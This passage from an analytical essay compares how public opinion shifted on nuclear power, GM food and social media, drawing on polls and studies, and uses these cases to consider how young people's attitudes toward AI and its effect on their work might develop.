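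In the March 2026 poll, 59% of people aged 55 and over opposed a nuclear plant near their homes, compared with 47% of those aged 18 to 34. The gap might reflect lasting distrust from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but older people are also more likely to own a house whose price they want to protect. In the older group, 44% said the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 40% of the younger group, a difference well within the margin of error.

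Denmark offers better evidence of a cohort effect. It has never had a nuclear power station, but from the mid-1970s to 1985 a strong protest movement campaigned against building one. In *Atomkraft, ja tak?*, Hedegaard and Kongshøj (2025) compared Danish election surveys from 1979 and 1981 with their own survey from 2022. In all three, respondents said whether they agreed that Denmark would need nuclear power to meet its future energy demand. In 2022, agreement among people born from 1950 to 1970, who were young during the campaign, was 0.30 points lower on a five-point scale than among people born from 1990 to 2004. Danes born before 1950 did not differ from the youngest group.

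Age alone would not produce that pattern, because opposition would then keep rising or falling with age. In 1979 and 1981, younger Danes were less favourable to nuclear power than older ones, and that younger generation was still relatively hostile in its fifties and sixties. But the difference is modest, and Hedegaard and Kongshøj acknowledge that their 2022 survey alone cannot separate the effects of age and cohort.

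Political identity seems to have helped the Danish opposition last. Among people born from 1950 to 1970, voters for left-wing parties were 1.55 points less favourable to nuclear power than voters for centre-right parties. Among the youngest adults, who have heard nuclear power discussed as an answer to climate change, the difference was only 0.44 points. Danes who were young in the 1970s had joined or watched a movement that made opposition part of being on the left. Americans had experienced an accident, which frightened people of all ages and political views but apparently did not turn one generation against nuclear power for life.

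### Why Americans came round in the 2020s

The Gallup figures below come from *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and earlier Gallup polls, and the Pew figures come from Pew Research Center (2025). Gallup asks about using nuclear energy, while Pew asks about building more plants.

| Year | Favour nuclear energy (Gallup) | Favour more nuclear plants (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% | |
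| 2010 | 62% | |
| 2016 | 44% | 43% |
| 2019 | 49% | 49% |
| 2020 | | 43% |
| 2021 | | 50% |
| 2023 | 55% | 57% |
| 2025 | 61% | 59% |

On a different Gallup question, 46% of Americans in March 2026 wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39% in 2021 and the highest share since Gallup began asking in 2013 (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026).

Energy prices are the explanation for changes in support for nuclear power with the best long-term evidence. *Nuclear Cognition*, a review of 50 years of research by the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, concludes that support follows perceived energy scarcity more closely than fear of accidents or concern about climate. Pew's low readings fit this. Pew took its 2020 reading within two weeks of the day the American oil price briefly fell below zero. The most recent rise in support fits less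 well, because it came as the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025. People may now be thinking about future demand for electricity, some of it from AI data centres, rather than current bills.

Supporters of nuclear power most often cite climate change as their reason. When Pew asked them in 2025 to explain their view in their own words, 40% said nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, while 13% mentioned economic benefits. But the reason people give for an opinion may not be why they adopted it. Republican support grew by 16 points between 2020 and 2025, about as much as Democratic support. Republicans were turning against solar and wind power at the same time, so concern about the climate is unlikely to explain their shift. Bisconti (2021), in *Support for nuclear energy grows with climate change concerns*, found that Biden voters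 connected nuclear power with the climate and Trump voters with cheap, reliable electricity.

Politicians in both parties now back nuclear power, which lets their supporters approve of it for different reasons. This may have contributed to the recovery in public support, though politicians also follow public opinion.

Fading memory is the weakest explanation. Surveys do not show the young leading the recovery, although the Los Angeles Times' *A new generation finds promise in nuclear energy* (2024) describes enthusiastic students born long after Chernobyl. Support also rose too fast for generational replacement to explain it. People who turn 18 over a five-year period make up about 8% of adults. Even if all of them favoured nuclear power and everyone who died had opposed it, support would have risen by only about seven points, less than half of the 16-point rise in Pew's series. Most of the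 new supporters must have changed their minds. Older adults may have forgotten their fears, but no survey has measured that.

### GM food: distrust without an accident

One of the first GM foods in British shops, a purée made from GM tomatoes, sold well. The supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway stocked it from February 1996, with a clear label and a lower price than ordinary purée, but withdrew it three years later.

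No GM food had poisoned anyone in the meantime. But in March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Late that year, American soybeans arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed. Shoppers could not avoid the GM beans and saw no benefit from eating them, since the modification helped farmers control weeds.

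Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, recorded falling support for GM food in most member states between 1996 and 1999. Distrust was still widespread in 2010. George Gaskell and his colleagues, who analysed that year's survey for the Commission, found that opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one and that no country had a majority in favour.

GM food may have become a less pressing concern for Europeans since 2010. That year, 66% told Eurobarometer they were worried about GM ingredients in food, while in 2019 only 27% named them as a main concern. But in 2010 people answered about each risk separately, whereas in 2019 they chose a few from a list that included pesticides and antibiotics. Someone who still disliked GM food but feared pesticides more could have counted as worried in 2010 and not in 2019, so these figures are poor evidence that Europeans have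 come to approve of GM food.

European regulation probably helped the distrust last by making GM products less visible. Governments approved no new GM crops for several years from the late 1990s, and since 2004 food with more than 0.9% GM material in any ingredient has needed a label. Many manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label, so few Europeans got to try a labelled product and find it harmless, cheap or better. Meat and milk from animals that eat GM feed need no label, so many people consume them without knowing about the feed.

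Labels on GM food do not have to increase distrust. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk studied Vermont, which in 2016 became the first American state to require them, and found that opposition to GM food there fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. Shoppers may have felt more in control, or the plain wording may have seemed less alarming than they had imagined. Vermont is only one small state, but the result is evidence against the food industry's fear that shoppers would treat a label as a warning.

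Industry campaigns did better at winning votes than at improving opinion. In the summer of 1998 the seed and chemicals company Monsanto spent about £1 million on British newspaper advertisements for GM food. That autumn a leaked memo from its own pollster described a continuing collapse in public support. The advertisements clearly did not stop the collapse, but they may not have caused it, because a scientist's disputed claims that GM potatoes had harmed rats were in the news at the same time.

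In 2012, food and seed companies spent about $46 million to defeat a California ballot measure on labelling GM food, roughly five times what its supporters spent. In one series of polls, support fell from 61% in September to 44% in late October, and the measure narrowly lost. The companies' advertisements mostly argued that the law was badly written and would raise grocery bills, so voters could accept those arguments and still distrust the food. Two years later, Pew found that 57% of American adults thought GM food was generally unsafe to eat.

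American opinion of GM food shows no steady trend. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology found that opposition fell from 58% in 2001 to 46% in 2006, but support rose only from 26% to 27%. In Pew Research Center's later surveys, the share who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Only 38% called it unsafe in a survey from 2019 and 2020, but by then Pew had added the option of saying they did not know enough, and a third chose it.

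Eating GM food has not led Americans to accept it, even though farmers grow GM varieties on over 90% of the country's maize and soya land. In 2006, about six in ten Americans believed they had never eaten any. Evidence of safety would not be enough to persuade many opponents. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found in 2016 that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed GM food, and 71% of these opponents said they would oppose it whatever the balance of risks and benefits. Better pictures may likewise fail to persuade people who object to AI-made art because a machine made it.

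### Social media: more condemnation, little less use

Pew has asked American teenagers aged 13 to 17 three times how social media affects people their age:

| Effect on people their age | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative | 24% | 32% | 48% |
| Mostly positive | 31% | 24% | 11% |

Most teenagers kept using social media. In Pew's fall 2025 survey, about nine in ten teenagers used YouTube and more than six in ten used TikTok. About one in five said they were on TikTok almost constantly.

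In the 2024 survey, 45% of teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, up from 36% in 2022, and 44% said they had cut back. A count of users would not show either change, because teenagers who think they use it too much, or who go from three hours a day to one, are still users.

Many teenagers also think social media is worse for others than for themselves. In 2024, only 14% said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally, and about three-quarters said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. A teenager's use of social media therefore shows that she values it for herself, but she may still worry that it harms other people her age.

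Others stay because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. If their fellow students kept using it, they wanted $59 on average. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give it up. Taking the present situation as zero, an average student's position is:

| Situation | Value to the student |
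|---|---|
| Everyone uses TikTok | $0 |
| She quits and the others stay | −$59 |
| Everyone quits | +$28 |

She can choose only between the first two rows, so she keeps using TikTok. She would prefer the third, but can't make it happen alone. For Instagram the amounts were $47 and $10. These are averages, and many students would have been sorry to lose either service.

People also use social media out of habit. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated from an experiment with American smartphone users that 31% of the time people spent on social media was due to problems of self-control, meaning that they would have preferred not to spend it there.

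The same reasoning applies to the many young people who use AI but dislike it. A student who would like her whole class to give up chatbots may still use one because she could get worse marks if she stopped alone. Researchers could repeat the TikTok experiment with chatbots to learn how much student use depends on this fear of falling behind. Habit probably explains less of it, since few people ask a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula out of boredom, though companion chatbots may be different.

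### How AI compares

| | Nuclear power | GM food | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | Rare: the electricity is the same | Common in the US but unnoticed, rare in Europe | Constant | Frequent among the young |
| Benefit people can see | Little, except when energy is scarce | Almost none for shoppers | Friends and entertainment | Faster work, help with study |
| Dramatic accident | Three | None | Scandals, no single disaster | Security breaches, no single disaster |
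| Substitutes | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Ordinary food | Few while friends stay | Working unaided, at a disadvantage |
| Who gains most | Power companies, and customers if energy is short | Seed companies and farmers | Platforms and advertisers | AI companies, employers and some users |

These histories suggest that seeing a technology's benefits improves people's opinion of it more than exposure alone does. Americans ate GM food for years without coming to like it, and teenagers thought worse of social media as they kept using it. Support for nuclear power, which few people see, tended to rise when energy seemed scarce. Young people see benefits in AI, but the share who expected it to help them learn or work faster fell from 2025 to 2026. If they come to depend on it for something they value, such as better medical care, their opinion could recover as opinion of nuclear power did.

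Distrust can grow without a dramatic accident, as it did with GM food and has with AI, but an accident could still make AI more unpopular. After Three Mile Island, public opinion partly recovered within months. Yet American companies started almost no new reactors for about 30 years, though they finished dozens that were already under way. A brief surge in public anger can therefore affect an industry for a long time if it leads to new rules or frightens investors.

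Like nuclear power, AI also faces local opposition. In a 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% strongly, while 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, 34% strongly. But people can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and still be content with chatbots, just as they can want more nuclear power but not a plant nearby.

AI and GM food both raise the suspicion that companies take the profits and leave the public with the risks. But AI is much harder to avoid. A European who dislikes GM food can buy ordinary bread at little extra cost, so he can easily keep opposing it, whereas a young office worker who refuses to use AI may lose a promotion. That pressure could weaken her objections over time, or add resentment to them.

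Of the three, social media is the most like AI, because some of the same companies offer both and young people use both while condemning them. But AI's reputation has not simply followed that of social media. In 2025, teenagers were still slightly more positive than negative about AI's effect on society, though they had already turned sharply against social media.

Two differences weaken all these comparisons. The Breakthrough Institute argues that most people think about nuclear power only when a pollster asks, and that few hold strong views. Young adults encounter AI every week, so their opinions rest on more experience. AI also changes within months, while nuclear reactors worked much the same way in 2025 as in 1979. Someone who found chatbots unreliable in 2023 was judging a different product from the one on sale in 2026. That opinion may shift in either direction as AI improves, because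 better AI is more useful to a student but also more capable of replacing her.

### The missing parallel is work

None of the three older technologies threatened the careers of a large part of a generation, so a typical 22-year-old could dislike any of them without fearing for their own income. Nuclear power competed with coal, which mattered greatly to miners but very little to most young people. Even among nuclear power's supporters in Pew's 2025 survey, only 1% gave jobs as their main reason for supporting it. GM crops changed farming, and social media hurt newspapers while creating some new jobs in marketing.

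Young people are more likely to think AI will harm them personally than to think social media does. In 2024, 48% of teenagers thought social media was bad for people their age, but only 14% thought it was bad for them. In 2026, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, and 37% expected it to be bad for them personally. The comparison is inexact because the groups differ in age and the AI question asked about the next 20 years rather than the present.

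A threat to one's own career is harder to forget than a distant accident. An American frightened by Three Mile Island could go for years without thinking about reactors, but a graduate who blames AI for her unsuccessful job search is reminded of it with each application. If her career later goes well, though, that could prove her wrong in a way that nuclear power's safety record never did for people who feared reactors.
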